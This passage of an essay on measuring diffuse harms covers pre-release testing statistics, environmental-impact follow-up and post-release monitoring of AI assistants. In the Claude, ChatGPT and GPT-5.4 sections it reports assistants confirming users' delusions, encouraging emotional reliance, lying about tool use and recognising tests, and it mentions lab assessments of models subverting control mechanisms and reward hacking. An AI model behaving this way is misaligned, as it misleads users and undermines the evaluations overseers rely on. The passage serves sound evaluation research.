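The complaint about delay applies to AI as well. If anyone could sue without having suffered harm, a competitor might block a useful medical system for two years. Judges could reduce that risk by ordering the provider to complete its assessment while the system stayed in use, unless the possible harm was serious or hard to reverse.

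### Who could take responsibility

One candidate is the largest provider in a market. It can see how thousands of customers use its product, and it has the staff to study the results. In a market with one dominant supplier, this might be enough. But the supplier has a financial reason to find little harm, and it cannot see its competitors' data. If ten companies each had a tenth of the market, even a perfect study by one of them would cover only a tenth of the use. A provider's size is also an unreliable guide to the harm its system can do. *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (2022), a blog post that draws on Smuha's work, points out that a system of any scale can harm society through its connections with other systems and companies. The three fraud detectors, for example, could all come from small suppliers.

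A sector regulator has more power. A benefits ministry could require all three offices to report which families they had flagged, then match the records and forbid the offices to stop more than one payment to a family at a time. Because the ministry controls the offices, even the majority's test in *Seven County* would not excuse it from acting. But a sector regulator sees only its own sector. A schools regulator may know every product that schools buy but nothing about what pupils use on their phones.

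A public body that doesn't regulate any industry, such as a national statistics office, could measure the total effect across sectors. It would need strict privacy rules if it linked records about individual families, and it could not order anyone to change anything.

It would probably work best for one body to measure the total effect and another to act on it. The statistics office could publish the total, using figures that providers had to supply, and the sector regulator could be required to respond when the total passed a set level. A school considering a new assistant would then only have to estimate how much that assistant would add. The law would have to name the regulator responsible for each total in advance, because when several bodies share responsibility for an effect, each can reasonably assume that another is dealing with it.

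## What testing before release can and cannot detect

Making someone responsible for a harm does little good if their tests can't detect it. Before an AI assistant is released, testers see only a sample of people and conversations, and have to infer from it what will happen to everyone else. The sample may contain no cases of a rare harm, and it may contain thousands of cases of a small harm that testers can't distinguish from ordinary differences between people.

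### When a test finds no cases

As keyhole surgery spread in the early 1990s, some surgeons reported series of operations without a single death or complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that this proves little. By the "rule of three", if a complication has not happened in *n* operations, and *n* is more than 30, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. A surgeon with 300 trouble-free operations therefore can't rule out a complication rate of 1 percent.

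The 3 comes from the chance of a run with no complications. If each operation has a probability *p* of going wrong, the chance that *n* in a row go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. That chance is 5 percent when *np* is about 3. So if the true rate were above 3/*n*, the surgeon would have had a more than 95 percent chance of seeing at least one complication.

Suppose a developer tests an assistant in a set of conversations, finds nothing harmful and releases it to people who have 100 million conversations a day with it. The table shows how much harm could still occur despite that test result.

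| Clean test conversations | Highest rate still possible | Harmful conversations a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 300 |

These numbers are upper limits, and the true number may be zero. But developers' tests usually fall near the top of the table. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a typical test set has hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day.

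The rule also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and are independent of each other, and that the testers recognise the harm when they see it. If 50 employees hold 200 conversations each, the developer may learn little more about the public from the 10,000 results than from 50. If the testers recognise only half of the harmful conversations, the ceiling doubles to 6/*n*.

### When the harm is small

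To detect a small harm that affects many people, testers have to compare a group that uses the product with a group that doesn't. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, give a standard formula for the number of people needed in each group:

*n* = 16σ²/δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference the testers want to detect, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much people ordinarily differ. With groups of this size, the testers have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of δ, and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there is no difference.

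The formula follows from how much the difference between two group averages varies by chance, which is given by its standard error, σ√(2/*n*). Testers usually call a difference statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone produces one that large only 5 percent of the time. For 80 percent of tests to exceed that threshold, the true difference, δ, must be 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.8 in total. Solving δ = 2.8σ√(2/*n*) for *n* gives 15.7σ²/δ², which Kohavi and colleagues round up to 16σ²/δ².

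Suppose a homework assistant lowers pupils' marks for unaided writing by 0.02 standard deviations. A trial would need 16/0.02², or 40,000, pupils in each group to detect this. If the standard deviation is 15 marks, the average pupil loses 0.3 of a mark, too little for a teacher to notice. But if the marks follow a bell curve and the pass mark is one standard deviation below the average, about 4,900 more pupils in every million would fail.

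For a harm that people either suffer or don't, σ² is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the usual rate. Suppose 1 percent of an assistant's users become dependent on it, and a new version would raise that to 1.1 percent. Then σ² is 0.0099 and δ is 0.001, so the developer needs about 160,000 people in each group. Among 100 million users, the increase would mean 100,000 more dependent people.

Small tests therefore provide very little information about diffuse harm. If the homework company tested only 1,000 pupils per group, it would have about a 7 percent chance of a statistically significant result, barely more than the 5 percent chance it would have if the assistant had no effect. The company should expect to find no significant effect whether or not the assistant does harm. Publishing the margin of error, about 0.09 standard deviations, would be more informative. It would show that even if the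 two groups had identical average marks, the assistant could be doing more than four times as much damage as in the example.

The four-week trial of text and voice chatbots had 981 participants. If a third of them used each mode, a simple comparison of two modes would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, which is 11 times the loss in the writing example. Measuring the same people before and after makes a trial more sensitive, but it could not plausibly make this one sensitive enough to detect a loss that small.

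When a small test does find an effect, the estimate is likely to be exaggerated. Kohavi and colleagues describe a published comparison of two web pages, in which 3 of 82 visitors responded to one page and 12 of 75 to the other. The publisher announced an improvement of 337 percent. The test would have needed about 41,600 visitors per page to detect even a 10 percent improvement, which would be large for a single change. In the trial with 1,000 pupils per group, a difference has to be at least 0.09 standard deviations to count as significant, so any significant result would be more than four times the size of the true effect. About one in nine significant results would also point the wrong way, suggesting that the assistant improved pupils' writing.

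Testers who check many outcomes also raise more false alarms. If they measure 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5 percent significance level and the product affects none of them, the chance of at least one significant result is 64 percent (1 − 0.95^20). They can prevent most false alarms by requiring stronger evidence for each outcome, but they then need nearly twice as many participants to detect an effect of the same size.

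The same arithmetic makes a cumulative harm much easier to detect as a whole than in parts. Suppose the number of salmon in a river varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 30 percent. To detect a 2 percent loss from one dam, biologists would need 3,600 years of counts before the dam and 3,600 after it. To detect the loss of a third of the run from 20 dams, they would need about 13 years before and 13 after. If 20 AI tools each lowered pupils' writing marks by 0.02 standard deviations and the losses added up, a comparison between pupils who used all 20 and pupils who used none would need only 100 in each group, although it would be hard to find 100 pupils willing to give up all 20.

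### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Developers have a much larger sample after release. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025 to find out how often an assistant might leave people less in control of their own lives. They consider people disempowered in a situation to the extent that they have false beliefs about it, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

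A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values or does afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. They rated each of three types of disempowerment on a four-level scale from none to severe.

| Potential for | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The assistant supports questionable beliefs or gives biased information | The assistant confirms delusions or invents information |
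| Distorted value judgments | The user regularly lets the assistant decide what is right or wrong | The user systematically hands over moral judgment |
| Distorted actions | The user regularly delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions in several areas of life |

A small AI model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that includes any cases where one rated a conversation moderate and the other rated it severe. The small model also wrongly removed a little over 10 percent of the conversations that should have counted as moderate or severe.

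The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, at 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In one group of these conversations, Claude assured users that family members or government agencies were conspiring against them, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Severe ratings for value judgments and actions were less common, but each still occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues estimate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

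They also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or cancelling a subscription. In 0.018 percent, users had acted against their values. Some of these users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and said things like "it wasn't me". These rates probably understate the harm, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never go back to say so.

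If severe potential belief distortion occurs in 0.076 percent of conversations, the rule of three implies that a developer would need about 4,000 representative test conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. The developer could afford that test, but a single case in 4,000 would be easy to dismiss as a fluke. Detecting a 10 percent rise in the rate would take about 2.1 million conversations with each version of the assistant. At 100 million conversations a day, that rise would add 7,600 cases daily.

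Sharma and colleagues also tracked the rates over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. People were having more conversations about risky subjects, such as relationships, but the rates also rose within those subjects.

The increase roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it was too gradual for the release alone to explain. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Or the models may have made fewer basic mistakes, so that fewer people left ratings to complain and personal conversations became a larger share of the sample.

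Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three types of harm. They also rated conversations above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only when users had apparently made judgments or taken actions against their values, often with signs of regret. A developer who relied on ratings, as OpenAI partly did with GPT‑4o, could therefore miss this kind of harm.

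Training on people's preferences does not necessarily make the problem worse, though. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. For each prompt, they used a scoring model trained on human preferences to pick the best of up to 32 answers. The chosen answers were about as disempowering as the rest.

This is good evidence that such conversations occur regularly, but it can't show that Claude caused the harm, because there was no comparison group. A user who believed in a conspiracy might have held the belief just as firmly after talking to a friend. The analysis also examined each transcript separately, so it could have missed a dependence that grew over 50 short conversations. Other assistants may have different rates.

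The definition also leaves out most losses of skill. For Sharma and colleagues, a sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars isn't disempowered if GPS works just as well. A pupil who can't write unaided would count as disempowered only if the loss affected their ability to understand the world or to judge and act by their own values.

### OpenAI's figures on distress

A few months earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) had estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of distress.

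| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the row on suicide, the percentage of users counts only explicit signs of suicidal thoughts, while the percentage of messages also counts implicit ones. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the news article *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted the first two percentages of users into 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week.

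These are counts of people in distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Some users of any product this popular will be suicidal, and many may have been suicidal before they opened the app. To learn whether ChatGPT makes distress more or less common, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who don't use it.

Signs this rare are also hard to count. OpenAI compares the task to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. In a population of a million, 100 people would be sick. A test that catches 99 of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the healthy will also flag almost 10,000 healthy people. Making the test slightly stricter or looser could greatly change the number of people flagged.

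OpenAI therefore also tests its models on deliberately difficult conversations. In more than 1,000 that involved emotional reliance, an updated GPT-5 model behaved as OpenAI wanted 97 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the previous version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built these tests around cases its models were handling badly, so the percentages don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. OpenAI estimates that, in real use, the update cut unwanted responses in conversations about emotional reliance by about 80 percent.

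### Forecasting failures from real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI have since tried to predict real failure rates before release, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took conversations that users had held with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checked these replies for 20 kinds of failure. After the new model's release, the same grader checked its real conversations. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies.

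| Failure | Older model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging harmful emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Giving unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Lying about the use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |

The team correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple. They also forecast that replies encouraging emotional reliance would become slightly rarer, but these became two and a half times as common. The team made these forecasts after GPT-5.4 came out but before looking at the results.

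Across several releases, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted whether a failure would become more or less common in 84 percent of the cases where its rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change, partly because many rates hardly changed. They think most of the largest errors came from differences between the test system and the real product, which engineers could fix.

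A new kind of failure must be more common than a known one before anyone notices it. With about 700,000 real conversations from GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues could expect to find a new kind if it occurred at least once in 35,000 conversations, assuming their audit noticed anything that appeared ten times. By the rule of three, a perfect grader looking for a known failure in the same conversations would probably find a case even if it occurred only once in 233,000.

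A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a million simulated ones. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, try to predict such failures without observing one. They estimate how likely each test question is to produce a dangerous answer, even if that probability is tiny. They then look at how the highest probabilities rise as they add questions, and extend the trend. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from the most dangerous of 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

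An error of up to tenfold may be acceptable if the alternative is to assume there is no risk. But the method works only if the harm is visible in a single answer, such as instructions for making a poison, and the test questions resemble the ones people will ask. It could not forecast a loss of writing skill, because that harm isn't visible in any single answer.

### Testing the people most at risk

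Testers can also look where harm is most likely. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for disempowerment in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software. If severe belief distortion were ten times as common in some group as in the general public, 400 conversations with that group would be as likely to reveal a case as 4,000 with the general public.

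But the testers have to know which group that is, and they can't ethically expose people in crisis to an untested assistant. Focusing on one group also wouldn't help with a harm that falls on everyone equally, such as a chatbot that wastes half an hour of each user's time.

Results from difficult cases can also mislead testers about ordinary ones. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts, which were based on ordinary conversations, with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. Of 13 substantial changes in failure rates, the existing tests correctly predicted the direction of 7, about what chance would produce, while the forecasts correctly predicted 12. Testers can include extra high-risk conversations and correct for the excess by giving each one less weight in the total, if they know how common such conversations are in real use.

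### Simulating long conversations

Detecting harm that builds up during a conversation requires a longer test. Sharma and colleagues examined groups of conversations for distorted beliefs, and in most groups the distortion grew as the conversation went on. The conversations about persecution often ran to more than 30 exchanges. A developer can test for such harm by having a second AI model play a troubled user for 100 messages. OpenAI has built a set of long conversations, chosen because models were likely to fail in them, and estimates that its latest models remained more than 95 percent reliable.

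Testing with a simulated user can show whether the assistant keeps agreeing with a delusion, but not whether a real person would leave their spouse because of it. Testing with a simulated pupil can't show whether real pupils would lose writing skills, because the simulated pupil has none to lose. The model under test may also detect that the user is artificial and behave better than usual. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to distinguish tests from real use, it correctly identified at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from conventional tests and mislabelled only about 5 percent of real conversations as tests.

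Williams and colleagues started their tests from real conversations, which makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. Some of these conversations are already long, and in preliminary experiments they found no clear benefit from simulating further exchanges. But an older model wrote the earlier replies. If the new model would have encouraged a user's suspicions from the first message, a test that begins at the thirtieth can't show how the conversation would have developed.

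### Combining data from several developers

If ten developers each tested 4,000 people per group, none of them could reliably detect an effect of 0.02 standard deviations alone, but together they would have the 40,000 people per group they needed. To pool their results, they would have to measure the same thing. At present, OpenAI reports the share of weekly users and messages that show signs of distress, while Sharma and colleagues report the share of conversations with potential for disempowerment, so nobody can combine the two. Sharma and colleagues have published their rating instructions so that other developers can use them.

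Combining data makes an estimate more precise but doesn't correct errors that all the developers share. If every company's grader overlooked subtle flattery, ten times as much data would only make the companies more confident in the wrong answer. As with the hiring records, pooling could also hide one harmful product among nine safe ones. Unless the companies could match their records, which would raise serious privacy concerns, a person who used three assistants would be counted as three lighter users.

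Outside researchers can partly make up for not having company data by using public conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a collection of chats that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. When they used it to predict which of two models would fail more often, they were right 64 percent of the time. That is better than chance, but the chats are old, and the predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for recent private data.

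### Releasing in stages

A developer can also run the release as an experiment. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, recommend giving a new version to a small percentage of users first, to check for serious errors, and then expanding the trial until half the users have it. The developer assigns the new version at random, and both groups use the product at the same time. If dependence rises in only one group, neither a change in the season nor a change in the type of user can explain it.

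Without random assignment, the data can be very misleading. Kohavi and Longbotham report that Microsoft Office 365 customers who saw more error messages were less likely to cancel, but only because heavy users saw more errors and were also more likely to stay. The link between heavy chatbot use and loneliness could also be due to a third factor.

A large developer has enough users for such an experiment. Two groups of 160,000 people each would be 0.04 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. Measuring the right outcome is much harder. Companies prefer measures they can collect automatically within a couple of weeks, and these can improve when the product gets worse. Kohavi and Longbotham point out that people make more searches when a search engine gets worse, because they have to keep looking for an answer. A chatbot company that counted conversations could similarly mistake dependence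 for success. To detect a small loss of writing skill, it would have to have 80,000 pupils take a writing test.

People may also react to a change at first simply because it is new, so Kohavi and Longbotham advise running the experiment until the effect settles. Even then, the experiment will miss most of any harm that takes years to appear.

The groups can also affect each other. A pupil with the assistant may share its essays with a friend in the comparison group, which makes the difference between the groups look smaller. Assigning whole schools to each group largely prevents this, but it requires many more pupils, because pupils at the same school tend to get similar marks. If 5 percent of the variation in marks is between schools and each school contributes 100 pupils, the trial needs about six times as many pupils (1 + 99 × 0.05). Each group then needs about 238,000 pupils instead of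 40,000, drawn from nearly 2,400 schools.

Staged release also exposes people to the harm it is meant to detect, though far fewer than an immediate full release would. The developer can compare users who have the new version with users who don't only while it withholds that version from some of them. If everyone gets it after a month, there will be no users without it to compare with those who have had it for a year.

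## Checking effects after approval

Follow-up can catch harms that are too slow or too rare to show up in tests before approval, but only if someone keeps measuring and can act on the results.

### How follow-up works

Suppose an authority approves a new dam after biologists predict that it will stop 2 percent of the river's salmon. The monitors first choose an indicator, the quantity they will measure. The number of salmon that get past the dam is a good one because people want to protect the salmon. The number of times the company inspects its fish ladder would be easier to collect, but it would show only that the company was keeping a promise.

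The monitors then need counts from before the dam existed, made with the same methods as the later counts. Noble and Storey (2004), in *Towards increasing the utility of follow-up in Canadian EIA*, describe how much this preparation differs between projects. Before two hydroelectric stations opened on Quebec's La Grande river, researchers spent three years recording the river's condition. For the Ekati diamond mine in the Northwest Territories, analysts based most of their predictions about the natural environment on data from a single field season, which can't show how much a fish population varies from year to year.

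Finally, the monitors need counts from a similar river that isn't getting a dam.

| | Salmon before | Salmon after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| River with the new dam | 30,000 | 25,500 | −15% |
| Comparison river | 20,000 | 18,000 | −10% |

If the first river had declined by 10 percent like the second, it would still have 27,000 salmon. The dam therefore seems to have reduced the population by 1,500, or 5.6 percent of 27,000, which is nearly three times the predicted loss. Someone who compared only the first river's two counts would have blamed the dam for all 4,500 missing fish. Ecologists call comparing both rivers before and after the dam a before-after-control-impact design. *Guidance for Implementing the Impact Assessment Follow-up International Best Practice Principles* (Morrison-Saunders and Arts, 2024), written for IAIA with a panel of 13 experts, suggests this design as a way to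 keep the earlier and later studies consistent.

The comparison works only if salmon numbers in the two rivers would have changed by about the same percentage without the dam. If a factory had started polluting the second river, the dam would look less harmful than it was. Salmon numbers also vary so much that the monitors would need many years of counts on both rivers.

Once monitors have a reliable result, someone has to act on it. At a hydropower plant, for example, the authority might order the company to let more water past the turbines while salmon are migrating, and the monitors would then check whether that helped.

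### Why it is rare

A company needs an impact report to get its permit, but once it has the permit, monitoring can only cost it money. Suppose ten years of monitoring would cost $1 million and have a 20 percent chance of revealing a harm that costs $5 million to repair. On average the company would pay $1 million for monitoring and $1 million for repairs, and it can avoid both by not monitoring. The findings may also help neighbours sue the company. Meanwhile, the authority has moved on to the next application and may have no budget for checking the approved project.

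In 2023 the Office for Environmental Protection, a public watchdog that covers England, reviewed the country's environmental assessment system. It found that the main practical obstacles included weak monitoring, evaluation and reporting after decisions, and poor access to data and expertise. In the *Government response to the Office for Environmental Protection's review* (2024), UK ministers said they had obtained powers to replace the system, which came from EU law. A new system could require follow-up from the start, but the follow-up would still need funding.

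*Analysis of EIA Results for Construction of Road Transport Infrastructure* (Dvořáková, Hanušová and Keken, 2023) covers 43 complete Czech EIA reports for highway projects that began the process between 2003 and 2022. Assessors proposed monitoring noise after construction in 56 percent of the reports, water in 49 percent and vegetation in 47 percent, but wildlife in only 16 percent and soil in 7 percent. Only five reports included a proposal to check whether measures to protect animals, such as those that prevent collisions with vehicles, had worked. These figures count proposals, so they probably overstate how much monitoring took place.

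The Czech researchers also tested whether newer reports proposed more monitoring. They found a statistically significant increase for vegetation and wildlife but not for the other five types they tested, and concluded that assessors had not learned from earlier projects. Their 43 reports are too few to support that conclusion, and they show the low level of monitoring much more clearly than any trend. The estimated trend was upward for all seven types. For noise, the odds that a report proposed monitoring rose by about 0.8 percent a month, which would multiply them by 2.6 over ten years, but this could be due to chance. The two significant increases could also be due to chance, because the researchers ran seven tests.

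### Projects that people did monitor

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on England's east coast, took eight years to build, and its developer paid for monitoring throughout. *Auditing the Socio-economic Impacts of a Major Construction Project* (Chadwick and Glasson, 1999) used the results to check forecasts of social and economic effects, including traffic. For 60 percent of the predictions that could be audited, the outcome fell within the predicted range or within 20 percent of the predicted value. One in seven was wrong by more than 50 percent. The developer's forecasts were not consistently too high or too low, so the errors don't look like an attempt to win approval.

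Researchers at Oxford Brookes University have twice audited the construction of a newer station, Hinkley Point C in Somerset. Their second audit, *Hinkley Point C Peak Construction* (2024), shows how quickly a forecast can become obsolete. The developer, EDF Energy, originally expected a peak of 5,600 workers on the site. A review that ended in 2022 raised the figure to 8,600, and by 2024 EDF was working on another plan that would probably take it above 12,000, more than twice the original forecast.

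A larger workforce needs more housing, buses and school places. EDF wrote six papers reassessing the local effects after the first increase, and the auditors revised some of their targets to match. They found that the share of local people in the workforce had held up well as numbers grew, and that housing support seemed to be working. But workers' car-sharing was less effective than predicted, and the number of workers' children in local schools looked likely to be much higher than expected.

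The Hinkley Point auditors could not do the same for wildlife, water or air, because EDF and its regulators had published too little detailed environmental data. The auditors had to assume that regulators had these effects under control. In *Monitoring and auditing the local socio-economic and environmental impacts* (2020), Glasson, Durning and colleagues, who carried out the first audit, call monitoring and auditing an "Achilles heel" of the planning process.

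The funders of the Hinkley audits paid for them because they could use the results. Four English councils funded the second audit through a group of local authorities that host nuclear plants or expect to. Councils in Suffolk had already drawn on the first audit when they argued for conditions on another station, Sizewell C. A small town that will see only one large project in a generation has no such reason to fund an audit.

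A monitoring programme may not collect the data needed to test predictions. At Hibernia, an oil platform built off Newfoundland in the 1990s, a working group ran a programme meant to check the accuracy of the social and economic forecasts. Noble and Storey report that auditors had 86 predictions to check after removing vague and obsolete ones and adding some newer ones. They had no monitoring data for 67 of these and inadequate data for another 11, leaving eight they could check. One of the eight was badly wrong, as the project employed 4,019 people in 1994, its busiest year, instead of the predicted 2,265.

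Monitors can also collect plenty of data that they can't use. By 1993 the company that ran the Rabbit Lake uranium mine in Saskatchewan had gathered about 7,000 samples of air, water, sediment, plants and fish over two decades. But it had changed how it tested fish in 1982, 1984 and 1986, and had thrown out the results for 1989 and 1990 because of quality problems. Nobody could find the vegetation plots that monitors had marked out in 1979. A government review panel concluded that there was little comparable data on what the mine had done to the fish, which mattered a great deal to people living nearby.

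Based on cases like these, Noble and Storey argue that Canadian law should require companies to check whether the project has met its environmental objectives, rather than verify their predictions. I think they are right about cumulative harm. Unlike separate checks on 20 dams, a check against an objective such as "at least 25,000 salmon a year" would show a problem as soon as the run fell below that number, whatever the cause. But it wouldn't show which dam was responsible, so the authority would still need the comparison river before it could fairly bill anyone. And if nobody checks predictions, forecasters will keep making the same errors.

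### Adaptive management

When an authority doesn't know how serious an effect will be, it can approve the project on condition that the company monitors the effect and changes what it does in response. This is called adaptive management. Morrison-Saunders and Arts distinguish it from learning from mistakes, because the company has to plan the monitoring and the response in advance. They recommend setting a limit beyond which the effect is unacceptable, and a trigger below that limit to leave time for a response. A wind farm might have a limit of 20 dead bats a month and a trigger of 10, at which the company would have to stop the turbines on calm nights in late summer.

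The main objection to adaptive management is that it lets an authority approve a project on the promise of later corrections that never happen. Stopping a wind farm's turbines after construction deprives the company of income from something it has already paid for, and customers may depend on the electricity, whereas refusing permission beforehand ends only a plan. Morrison-Saunders and Arts acknowledge that shutting down turbines to protect birds can make a wind farm unprofitable, and advise discussing such limits during planning. If the company leaves that discussion until birds are dying, the loss of profit, which would have been a good reason not to build the wind farm, becomes a reason not to enforce the limits.

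They also warn against using adaptive management to excuse badly designed protective measures or to approve a project before anyone has collected baseline data. They restrict it to effects that people can reduce or reverse, so it can't be used for the loss of a mussel that lives in only one river.

The guidance suggests ways to make the correction more likely. The authority can require a financial guarantee, so that there is money for repairs even if the company runs short or has sold the site. It can also write penalties into the approval, starting with a chance to fix the problem and ending in court. Morrison-Saunders and Arts note that softer pressure, such as complaints and damage to a company's reputation, typically works only when backed by legal penalties.

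With these safeguards, adaptive management seems better than the usual alternative of approving a project and not checking its effects afterward. But the guidance rests on expert opinion and does not report how often companies have changed a project because it reached a trigger. So the objection may be right about ordinary practice, even if it is wrong about a well-written plan.

The authority also has to decide when monitoring can end. Under the guidance, it may stop studying an effect only after establishing that the effect won't happen, and failing to detect it isn't enough. Read strictly, this rule could require monitoring forever, since no study can rule out a very small effect. A more practical rule would let monitoring stop once the results, allowing for their margin of error, rule out any harm large enough to matter.

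### Monitoring AI after release

An AI company can do some kinds of follow-up far more cheaply than a dam company, because its servers can record every conversation, while a dam company has to send biologists to the river. Anthropic's researchers examined 1.5 million conversations from one week for signs that people were losing control of their lives.

But the records belong to the company, which has the same reasons as the dam company not to look for harm. They also leave out many of the outcomes that matter. A company that runs a homework tool can see how often a pupil asked for an essay, but not how well the pupil writes without help, which the school can assess. To find out whether heavier use goes with worse writing, somebody would have to match the company's records with the school's while protecting pupils' privacy.

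The product also keeps changing. A dam is much the same after a year, but an assistant that is updated every three weeks will go through 17 versions in that time. A year-long study could still show whether pupils who used the assistant became worse writers, which is what a school most needs to know. But it could not show which version caused the decline, or whether the latest one had fixed it. The company could help by publishing the date and purpose of each update, and by keeping a small, randomly chosen group of users on the older version for a few months.

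Article 72 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after they go on the market, starting in December 2027 for most of the listed uses. Providers will have to collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime, and use the data to judge whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. That could cover the three fraud detectors that stop all of one family's benefits, if the suppliers knew about each other and the offices shared their data.

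The monitoring duty in Article 72 is narrow. An exam-grading program could keep meeting the Act's requirements for accuracy and human oversight while the teachers who relied on it slowly became worse at judging essays. The homework assistant probably isn't a high-risk system, so its provider would have no duty under Article 72. The Act also requires providers and deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. If they kept the logs no longer than that, nobody could use them to trace a harm that took two years to appear.

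Providers of high-risk systems will also have to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them. The Act's definition covers deaths and serious harm to health, property or the environment, as well as serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights. Reporting should work well for a sudden failure that injures someone. It wouldn't work for the benefits chatbot, even if the rules applied to it, because a claimant's wasted half-hour doesn't count as a serious incident. It would also miss a pupil's loss of the ability to write, because that happens gradually and there is no single event to report.

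The auditors at Hinkley Point C faced a similar gap. They assumed that environmental monitoring there mostly covered breaches of legal limits, so a slow change within the limits might never be reported to the public. To detect diffuse harm, a regulator needs aggregate figures, such as the average time claimants spend on a claim each quarter, reported on a fixed schedule whether or not anything has gone wrong.

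### Outside assessors inside AI companies

In the autumn of 2026, two leading AI developers began letting outsiders work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from the evaluation organisation METR. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious users or competitors, so it would let outsiders study the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that the company can't veto their findings.

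Anthropic can still remove information from them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and to list important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that something is missing, which readers of the Hinkley environmental data could not be sure of, but they still can't check the reasoning.

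In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to run it.

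Two of the assessors have described their tasks in detail, and neither task includes diffuse harm to users. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to control them or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure used to train it. Manipulation is the closest of these to diffuse harm, since a manipulative assistant could slowly change what millions of people believe. But Transluce will assess OpenAI's tests of its models, not how those models have affected users.

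This focus is reasonable. A model that escapes control could do far more damage than one that weakens pupils' writing, and the assessors are experts in models, not in education or public health. The same arrangement could help in studying diffuse harm if a company invited people with the right expertise. They would need access to usage records and the right to publish, including the right to say what the company had removed. Even during a short stay, they could study slow effects if the company had kept several years of records. Publishing would cover only the monitoring half of follow-up, so someone outside the company would also need the power to act on their findings.

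### A sample trigger clause

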